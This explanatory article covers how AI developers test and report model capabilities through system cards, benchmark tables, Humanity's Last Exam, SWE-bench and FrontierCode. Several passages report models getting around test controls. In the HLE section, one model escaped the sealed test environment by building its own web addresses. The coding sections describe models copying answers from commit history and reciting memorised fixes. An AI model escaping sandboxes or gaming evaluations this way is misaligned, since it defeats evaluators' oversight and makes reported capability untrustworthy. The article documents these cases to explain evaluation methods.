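# How developers assess and report a new AI model's capabilities in biology, coding, reasoning and computer use

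## What developers publish when they release a model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available when it is released. In late 2026, the strongest come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which release new versions every few months. With each release, the company claims that the new model writes better software, answers harder questions or does more office work than its predecessors and competitors. It also judges how dangerous the model is, in particular whether somebody could use it to cause mass harm. The company bases both the claims and the judgement largely on tests it ran itself, and presents them in two documents, a launch post and a system card.

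Developers write the launch post for customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes what the company's engineers did with the models before release, such as formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. It also gives the price and explains how organisations can apply for the less restricted version. A launch post is usually accompanied by a table comparing the model's scores with those of competing models. Anthropic published the table for Fable 5.2 on the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

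A system card (some developers say "model card") is the long technical report that accompanies a model and gives its capability and safety test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, is more than two hundred pages long, and its chapter on capabilities takes up about forty. The rest covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, responses to harmful requests, how the model behaves when it works on its own, its alignment and its possible welfare. Researchers and competitors read these reports, and regulators presumably do too, since Anthropic ties its risk testing to a compliance framework for California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. Anthropic ran most of the tests in the card itself and used outside evaluators for some. It also periodically publishes a risk report covering all its models, and each system card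 explains how the new model changes that assessment.

OpenAI also publishes a shorter document for people who won't read the full card. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released on 3 September, summarizes the safety findings in seven points and links to the full card. The full card can change after release. OpenAI (2026) amended Astra's twice in its first month, once to add results on updated alignment tests and once to add an appendix on a new product built on the model.

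### Benchmarks, harnesses and effort

Most of the numbers in these documents come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, is a typical example. Each task places the model inside a simulated company with 47 applications, such as a customer database and a chat service, and gives it one instruction in plain English. The model has to find the right functions in those applications, make dozens of calls to them in the right order, follow the company's written policies and avoid distractions that the designers planted. A program then inspects the simulated company to check, for instance, that the right customer records changed. The model gets credit for the task only if every check succeeds.

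Zapier keeps the tasks behind its public leaderboard private. This guards against contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data or within its reach during the test. Benchmarks can also become saturated, meaning that the best models all score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes them and a further point or two means very little. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign, and the model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its danger thresholds. The company called the result inconclusive because the test looked saturated and used simulated people as targets.

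A language model by itself only takes in input and produces text. To work in a simulated company, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, passes it the task and collects its answer. Harnesses differ, so a published score depends on both the model and its harness. When Anthropic compared its models with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one set of technical tasks, its models ran in Claude Code (Anthropic's coding program), while the OpenAI figure came from a public leaderboard that had used Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. That comparison is reasonable for a customer choosing between the two products, but it shows less clearly which model is more capable, because the harnesses differed too.

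The effort setting controls how much computation a model may use to reason before it answers. Anthropic's settings are low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Higher settings cost more because the model writes more tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes), and how much they improve results varies. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Fable 5.1 did about as well at xhigh as at max while writing 19% fewer tokens.

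### One model under two names

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, which are the training and filters that stop a released model from helping with dangerous requests. Fable is on general sale and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives it only to organisations and researchers it has vetted.

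When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it explained why there were two versions. It argued that models of this class could give malicious people real uplift, meaning that these people would do better at a harmful task with the model than with their other resources, such as a search engine. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. It was no longer sure that this was enough, because the models had become better at real scientific work and well-resourced groups might want help with risky research that never mentions a weapon. Such a group would often ask the same questions as a vaccine researcher, so a filter broad enough to stop the group would also hinder the researcher.

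The filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and prevent the main model from responding. Instead of refusing a flagged request, the system usually passes it automatically to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. At first Fable 5 did this with most biology and chemistry requests. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of all sessions involved no fallback, but that figure covers all users and gives little indication of how often working biologists were affected. In August the company cut the biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), but still barred work such as virology and toxicology. With Fable 5.2, flagged biology requests generally go to an older model, Opus 5, and flagged cybersecurity requests go to the still older Opus 4.8.

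When the safeguards are on during a test, the score may partly reflect the fallback model's work. Toolathlon is a benchmark of 108 tasks in everyday office and web software. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 through it three times, for a total of 324 attempts, and the fallback model did some or all of the work in 11 of them. The classifiers ended four more attempts, which Anthropic counted as failures. Its practice differs from test to test. On AutomationBench, Fable 5 scored zero wherever the safeguards were triggered.

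Switching to Mythos removes much of this interference but not all of it. In the September card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" in one passage and "more permissive" ones in another, and the second description fits the testing better. Refusals lowered the results when experts probed the model on weapons, and also in several of the automated biology tests. For these tests Anthropic used a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training that developers use to measure full capability. Even this version sometimes refused or underperformed. It was also an earlier snapshot from training, so its results come from a model similar but not identical to the released one. A cruder remedy is the refusal-adjusted score, which counts each question the model declined as a correct answer and so can overstate the model's ability but not understate it.

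### Reading the Fable 5.2 table

Anthropic's November table lists 14 benchmarks and has a column for each of five models: Fable 5.2, its predecessor Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 (the cheaper model that Anthropic recommends for most everyday work), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Above the table, Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 "sets a new bar in coding and the sciences". The claim looks modest at a glance, because Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 has the best figure on 12 of the 14 benchmarks and leads on a thirteenth by one of two measures.

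Ten of the cells for competitors, however, hold only a dash: three for GPT-6 Astra and seven for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic doesn't explain the dashes. According to its September card, figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies' own publications or from public leaderboards, and Anthropic ran the tests itself only in some cases. A dash therefore probably means that nobody had published a number, not that the competitor did badly. On three benchmarks (one in cybersecurity, one in protein design and one in web search) both competitors are missing, so Anthropic's model leads only other Anthropic models. That leaves nine benchmarks on which it leads at least one competitor. One of the nine is a cybersecurity benchmark where, according to a footnote, each company's scores come from different tasks. Of the other eight, it leads both competitors on five and only GPT-6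 Astra on three.

According to the main footnote, every score is for the model's highest available effort unless its cell is labelled otherwise. A few cells are, such as those for Fable 5.2 (xhigh) and Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) on one coding benchmark. Scores in the three Anthropic columns are with safeguards on unless labelled otherwise. Anthropic does not state how the competitors' safeguards were set, except that one cybersecurity score is for a special version, GPT-6 Cyber.

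The protein design row is one of the labelled exceptions. Its scores are for Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5.1, and for Opus 5.5 "without safeguards". If Anthropic had tested Fable on this task, the classifiers might have routed much of the work to Opus 5, and the score would have reflected a mix of the two models. The Mythos scores show what the model can do in biology, so they are suited to judging misuse risk. They don't show what an ordinary customer would get, because using Mythos requires passing Anthropic's vetting.

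Two of the rows on office work show how much can hang on the choice of measure.

| | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (tasks passed) | 51.4% | 42.5% | 31.4% | 53.9% | 41.4% |
| AA-Briefcase (rubric) | 66.1% | 61.2% | 61.5% | 61.8% | 52.0% |
| AA-Briefcase (Elo) | 1785 | 1800 | 1669 | 1611 | 1569 |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads on AutomationBench, 2.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2, which improved on its predecessor by 20 points in about ten weeks. Anthropic's table gives no margins of error, so readers can't tell whether the 2.5-point gap would appear again in a second run.

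AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, uses projects that would take weeks, with many linked tasks and thousands of source files. It produces two scores, and a different model leads on each. For the rubric score, graders check the work against a list of requirements, and Fable 5.2 meets the most. For the other score, a panel of AI models compares pieces of work two at a time, and the results are used to calculate an Elo rating, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one competitor will beat the other. Opus 5.5 leads by 15 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 52 of every 100 comparisons.

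The two measures can rank models differently because the head-to-head judging also covers how well a model analyses and presents its material. In September, Fable 5.1 beat the older Opus 5 on the rubric and on analysis but lost to it on presentation. The table doesn't include this breakdown for the newer pair, though the same explanation would fit. The mismatch is more striking for Gemini 4 Carbon, which slightly beats Opus 5.5 on the rubric but has an Elo rating that implies it would lose about three in four comparisons.

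A model's Elo rating can also change between reports. Fable 5.1 fell from 1694 points in the September card to 1669 in the November table, a bigger change than the 15 points that now separate first place from second. Its rubric score was 61.5% in both. The benchmark had moved to a new version in between, and an Elo rating also depends on which other models are in the pool.

### The thresholds for dangerous capability

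To judge whether a model is dangerous, developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that they define in advance and at which they commit to stronger safeguards. A high score on a biology test does not settle that judgement by itself. It would be irresponsible to test a model by having people build a weapon with it, so much of the evidence comes from proxy tasks, which are harmless tasks chosen because they require some of the same skills as dangerous ones.

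Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. Anthropic holds that the main barrier to these is that only a small number of world-leading specialists have the necessary expertise. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace one of these specialists, so that a well-resourced team could go from design to deployment without recruiting one. Anthropic treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities and placed both Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed the Mythos 5.2 decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November system card.

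OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 to guide how it recognises progress in capability and plans its response. The framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each field of risk. Under the April 2025 version, a model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices with a basic relevant background meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering cycle for a biological threat without human intervention. High is close to Anthropic's CB-1, and Critical overlaps with CB-2, although Anthropic's definition does not cover a model working without human intervention.

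Google's nearest equivalent is a "critical capability level" called CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) uplift 1. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches this level if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. Google defines these actors by their resources, while Anthropic and OpenAI look first at people's training, so a model could in principle reach one company's threshold and not another's.

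GPT-6 Astra's much-publicised Critical rating is for cybersecurity. That field has its own thresholds and tests, such as attacks on simulated company networks, which need separate treatment. The evidence on biology, coding, reasoning and computer use does not depend on the rating.

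## Exam questions as a measure of multidisciplinary reasoning

The "multidisciplinary reasoning" row of Anthropic's November table gives scores on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 exam questions with short, known answers. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, built it with Scale AI, an American company that sells data and testing services to AI developers. They wanted a harder exam because the best models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge.

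### Building the exam

Nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries wrote the benchmark's questions, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published together with the HLE Contributors Consortium. Most contributors were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered co-authorship for any accepted question, plus $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500.

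Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. Biology and medicine account for 11%, computer science and AI for 10%, physics for 9%, chemistry for 7% and engineering for 4%, while humanities, social science and other subjects make up the rest. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options. The others need an exact answer, such as a number or a formula. The organisers banned open-ended questions, matters of opinion and anything related to weapons of mass destruction.

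One published sample question is about hummingbirds, which have a small oval bone on each side of the tail that their closest relatives lack. The bone sits in the sheet of tissue where one of the tail muscles attaches. The answer is the number of paired tendons the bone supports.

Before a human reviewer saw a question, contributors had to try it on four frontier models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. They also tried questions without images on two other models. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the contributors improve these questions, and the organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set.

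*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced the first version of the exam, which had 3,000 questions. After releasing it, the organisers ran a bounty programme for reports of errors. They also looked for questions that models could answer only with a search engine, and removed those that were easy to look up. They keep a separate private set of questions to check whether a model does suspiciously well on the public ones.

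Another AI model grades each response by comparing its final answer with the answer key, under instructions not to solve the problem itself or argue for a different answer. A lucky guess therefore gets full credit, and a correct answer is marked wrong if the key has an error.

### Scores since 2025

The 2025 scores below are from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, and the 2026 scores are from three Anthropic documents. A dash means these sources give no figure.

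| Reported | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | – |
| 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | – |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | – |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% |
| June 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| June 2026 | Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% |
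| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 57.2% |
| November 2026 | Opus 5.5 | – | 67.7% |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | – | 74.2% |

The lowest scores were partly by design, because GPT-4o and o1 had helped to filter the questions. They scored above zero only because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. The early models were also badly overconfident. GPT-4o's calibration error, roughly the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, was 89 points. Its stated confidence must typically have been about 90% for answers that were nearly all wrong. GPT-5's error was lower but still poor, at 50 points.

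For a while in 2026, the top scores with tools stayed between 63.6% and 65.0%, across Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 then scored about nine points higher. With 2,500 questions, the margin of error is under two points either way, so chance doesn't explain the jump, though it could explain the small differences among the earlier four models. Anthropic gives no HLE score for Gemini 4 Carbon and leaves OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra out of the table, so GPT-6 Astra is the only model from another developer in the comparison. As on other benchmarks, some of Fable's answers may have come from the fallback model.

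### What tools add

"With tools" means that the model can search the web, open pages and run code. Tools added 5.5 points to Mythos 5's score, or about 140 questions. The gain is modest, but the organisers had already removed the questions that were easy to look up. Weaker models gained more. GPT-5.5 improved by 10.8 points, while Fable 5.1 improved by only 4.1, perhaps because it had already learned much of what GPT-5.5 had to look up. Anthropic doesn't separate the effect of searching from that of running code, though running code could matter a lot because two-fifths of the exam is mathematics.

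A model that can search the web might find the answer key, since the questions and answers are public. Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss HLE, both in search results and when the model tries to open a page. Another Claude model then reads every transcript and flags any in which the tested model seems to have taken an answer from such a site. Anthropic marks the answer wrong in confirmed cases.

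By September Anthropic had added another restriction, after finding in internal tests that a model could get around the existing controls by constructing its own web addresses. These addresses sent the model's code to public web services, which ran it outside the sealed test environment and could make any web request for the model. The model can now open only addresses that have already appeared in its search results or elsewhere in the conversation.

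None of this helps if the model saw the answers during training, which is possible for any model trained since early 2025. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI list models released after the exam separately for this reason. Their private question set is a better check, but the scores in Anthropic's documents are for the 2,500-question exam. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat Anthropic's no-tools tests, because Mythos 5 reasons about some questions for more than an hour, which is the limit on the company's public interface.

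### Errors in the answer key

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, used its own literature-searching AI agent and independent experts to audit the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reported that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

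The filter probably made this worse, because when the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail and the question passes. If just 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of those got through, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 surviving questions, or 16%.

That invented figure is close to the organisers' own estimate. They twice recruited students from leading American universities to fully solve a sample of 200 questions, and organisers, question writers and students discussed each suspected error until they agreed. After the second round, the organisers estimated the expert disagreement rate for the public set at 15.4%, which they consider normal for a well-known benchmark.

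For biology, chemistry and health, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI found a rate of about 18%. They argue that FutureHouse's figure is higher mainly because of its method. When they counted every question to which a single reviewer objected, their own rate rose to 25%, but some of those objections proved wrong when another reviewer found support for the answer, for example in a decades-old paper. They also point out that some questions draw on unpublished laboratory experience, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option on the list. The argument about method is persuasive. Relying on unpublished experience is a problem for a benchmark, because outsiders can't check whether the answer is right, and the grader will treat it as right either way.

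A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026. A team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions using outside experts and repeated attempts by frontier models, and in-house experts made the final decision. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect the score, so not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong answer keys.

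The team's test results allow a better estimate of how many answer keys were wrong. Correcting the exam raised most models' scores on the text-only questions by 8 to 10 points. On the subset where the team had changed the question or the answer, scores rose by 30 to 40 points. These gains imply that the subset makes up about 26% of the text-only questions. The share with wrong answer keys is smaller, because many of the changes fixed notation or wording in the question.

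Some corrections are also debatable. In one technique for speeding up language models, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. One question was how often the target accepts the words if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than always, because of small numerical differences in how the hardware performs the two calculations. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is correct in theory, but an engineer might reasonably defend the original. The team also used frontier models to help find and check errors, so some of the higher scores may come from corrections that favour the answers models tend to give.

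Wrong keys limit the highest score that a model can honestly reach. If *w* is the share of wrong keys, a model that always gives the true answer scores 1 − *w*:

- at 15.4%, the organisers' estimate, the limit is 84.6%
- at 30%, if FutureHouse's rate applied to every subject, it would be 70%.

Fable 5.2 has already passed the second limit. Either errors are rarer in the other subjects, which seems likely, or the model sometimes gives the same wrong answer as the key, which could happen because it makes the same mistake as the question writer or because the key was in its training data. A model's score is (1 − *w*)*a* + *wb*, where *a* is its accuracy on sound questions and *b* is how often it matches a wrong key. At the organisers' error rate, Fable 5.2's accuracy on sound questions would be 88% if it never matched a wrong key and 84% if it matched one a fifth of the time. A fifth is about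 the highest score that any model in the Alibaba study got on the faulty questions before correction.

Either way, the exam has perhaps ten points of useful range left. Errors in the answer key matter less for ranking models. The seven models for which Zhai and colleagues published scores ranked in the same order before and after the corrections, except that the corrections broke a tie.

### The retirement of GPQA Diamond

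Scores on GPQA Diamond are already near the maximum. The benchmark, whose "GP" stands for "Google-proof", is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions from 2023 that specialists answer correctly and most other people don't. By June 2026 Mythos 5 averaged 94.1% on it. Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated and said it planned to stop reporting scores for future models, and the September system card has no section on it.

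That decision makes sense because a score of 94.1% means missing about 12 questions, each worth half a percentage point. A new model that scored 95% would have answered two more correctly, and a few ambiguous questions or errors in the answer key could easily hide or create a difference that small.

One remedy is to keep writing new questions, and the HLE organisers plan a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. ArXivMath already does this by taking research-level mathematics problems from newly posted papers each month. It has not stayed difficult for long. Mythos 5 scored 78.5% on the March and April problems, and Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% on June's, both without tools. Mythos 5.1's training data runs to June, so Anthropic could not rule out that the model had seen some of the papers.

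### Exams and research

A high HLE score is good evidence that a model has expert knowledge across many fields and can reason its way to known answers. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI state that high accuracy alone would not show that a model can do research independently. Because they excluded questions about weapons of mass destruction, the exam offers only indirect evidence about misuse.

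A model's exam scores can differ widely from its scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 tasks based on scientists' actual computing work. Fable 5.1 scored only 1.2 points higher than Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with tools, but more than twice as high on the research tasks (52.6% against 24.7%). In the November table, Opus 5.5 scores about ten points higher than GPT-6 Astra on HLE but about nine points lower on the research tasks. Someone who chooses a model for scientific work by its exam results could easily pick the wrong one.

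Even in those tasks, someone else sets the goal. A researcher also has to judge which problem is worth working on and when a surprising result is probably a mistake. An exam that supplies the question and accepts one answer tests little of this, and it doesn't test physical skill. A model may know how many tendons the hummingbird's bone supports but be unable to guide a student through the dissection.

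## Coding and computer use: tasks checked by a program

Coding and computer-use benchmarks give the model a task instead of a question. The model works on a computer, usually a virtual machine (a simulated computer that testers can reset after each attempt). It types a command or clicks a button, then chooses its next action based on what happened, until it reports that it has finished or runs out of steps or time. As on AutomationBench, a program then checks the result, such as the changed code or the edited spreadsheet.

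Testers can grade thousands of attempts without reading them, and the model can reach the right result by any route. But the program checks only what its writers thought to check. Developers have replaced several coding benchmarks since 2023, partly because the models improved and partly because people kept finding that the checks rejected good work and accepted bad work.

### From a bug report to hidden tests

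SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. Users who find a bug in a project describe it in a post called an issue. Somebody then writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, usually with tests, which are small programs that run the code and check its behaviour. The project's maintainers review the pull request and, if satisfied, merge it into the official code. SWE-bench's designers collected issues already resolved this way in 12 projects written in the programming language Python.

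One issue concerns pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of how other programs fit together. A user complained that it ignored type hints, which programmers add to show what kind of data a variable holds. In the user's example, a hint marked the variable *a* as text, and the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String".

The model receives this complaint and the project's code as it stood before the fix. After the model edits the code, the harness runs two sets of tests that the model has never seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. The second set passed before the fix and is run again to check that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

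On the pyreverse task, the hidden tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that comes from the real fix and doesn't appear in the issue. A model could fully solve the user's problem with a differently named function and still fail, because the tests would crash before checking any diagrams.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which still included the pyreverse task. SWE-bench Verified became a standard coding benchmark in release documents, but by February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

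OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for abandoning the benchmark. One was that flaws in the benchmark caused many of the remaining failures. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Over a third of the 138 had tests that required particular details of the code, as in the pyreverse example. Nearly a fifth had tests for things the description left out. For example, one task was based on a pull request that fixed three bugs in the mathematics library SymPy. Its tests covered all three bugs, but its description mentioned only one.

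The other reason was contamination. The issues and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, and found that all three had memorised at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recited a task's description and fix when given only the task's identification number, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. OpenAI published the most striking transcripts but did not report how many tasks each model had memorised, so the size of the effect is unclear.

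The two problems make each other worse, because remembering the real fix is one of the few reliable ways to pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software.

Later scores support OpenAI's argument. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 84%. The trade publication R&D World (2026) lists Mythos 5 at 95.5% in a table compiled from the developers' documents. To reach that score, Mythos 5 must have passed at least roughly 60 of the 82. Memory is one possible explanation, but a strong programmer might well choose the name `get_annotation` without having seen the fix. Still, the 1.6-point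 gap between Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview amounts to eight tasks, which is very little evidence of which model is the better programmer.

### SWE-bench Pro and the copied answers

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and draws on private projects as well as public ones. OpenAI had found less contamination in this benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. Within eight months, however, the best score on its 731-task public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, and OpenAI decided to audit SWE-bench Pro too.

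An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one before a researcher made the final decision, and five software engineers reviewed each one separately. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* therefore put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description specified one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

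Some of the faults can raise the model's score. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass; the agents' figure was 4.1%. Apart from those tasks, slightly under a quarter of the benchmark could reject good solutions. A model that failed all of that portion would score at most about 77%, which is below Mythos 5's 80.3%.

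In mid-June, the testing company Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents after finding that some models had passed tasks by copying the right answer from the project's commit history, the log of every change to its code. It substituted DeepSWE, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes as 113 tasks written from scratch. No project has adopted the solutions, so they don't appear in any commit history. Replacing this one component of the index raised GPT-5.5, running in Codex, from 65 points to 76 and put it ahead of Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73.

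OpenAI had a commercial reason to want developers to stop using SWE-bench Pro, since its GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% and Anthropic's Fable 5 had scored 80.0%. But OpenAI explained its method in detail, and Artificial Analysis, which has no model of its own to promote, had already dropped the benchmark for a different reason.

### Code that works but that maintainers would reject

Even a fair set of tests checks only whether the code works, while a project's maintainers will have to read, extend and repair it for years. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much difference this makes in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest.

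The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (sets of code changes) that five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written for 95 of the benchmark's tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the hidden tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good work, and found that they rarely were. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they would with any contribution, and either accepted each patch or requested changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

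METR also gave the maintainers 47 original human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions depend on the reviewer. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap between acceptance rates and test scores was 35 points.

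Many of the rejected patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke other parts of the code or failed to fix the bug. Claude Opus 4 got about as many patches accepted as its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of its rejections were for code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on, and may have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the models look worse by comparison. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. The study's biggest limitation now is its age, since the newest model it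 tested was over a year old when Fable 5.2 came out. METR found only weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, so nobody can work out today's gap between the two from these results.

### Grading code as a maintainer would

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark, FrontierCode, around the maintainer's decision. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, so the model has to work out more of what the maintainer wants.

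FrontierCode still uses hidden tests, but it adds several checks. The model has to write its own tests, which the harness runs on the original, broken code. They should fail, because a test that passes on broken code has not detected the bug. Another check limits which files the model may touch and how much it may change. An AI model reviews the style and readability of the code. For more open-ended tasks, an AI model can adapt the hidden tests to the names the tested model chose, which avoids the problem with `get_annotation`.

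The maintainer marks a requirement as a blocker if they would refuse to merge code that doesn't meet it. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it earns a weighted share of the points on the list. The FrontierCode score is the average across tasks, not the percentage of tasks solved. A model that met every blocker on 60% of the tasks and earned 80% of the points on each of those would score 48%.

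In one published task, the maintainer of a C++ project wanted a single function to print every warning. When a warning ran to several lines, Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line through the new function and the rest straight to the error output. Users would see the same text either way, so an ordinary test would pass. But if the maintainer later changed the function to save warnings in a file, the file would contain only the first line of each one. The maintainer had made this requirement a blocker, so the patch scored zero. Another maintainer might have merged it and fixed the extra lines by hand, and many FrontierCode scores must depend on such decisions.

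Cognition reports that FrontierCode misjudges 81% fewer solutions than other leading benchmarks. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't easily check that figure. Models can still look for answers during the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised version gives zero to any run in which the model consulted a source containing the solution.

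When FrontierCode appeared in June, the best model was Opus 4.8, with 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported 29.3% for Fable 5 the same month. By October Cognition had replaced the benchmark with *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which takes tasks from more projects and includes security patches and work on making software faster. The model solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than in the first version. The larger tasks showed differences between models that had looked almost equal.

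| | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 50.9% | 32.4% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the company's own coding model in September as within one point of Fable 5.1 on version 1.1 and 64% cheaper. On version 2.0, SWE-2 is more than eight points behind. It also fell behind Fable 5.1 on a later version of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks in a command-line terminal, where users type commands instead of clicking. SWE-2 scored 92.8% against Fable 5.1's 91.4% on version 2.1, but 27.3% against 55.8% on version 4.

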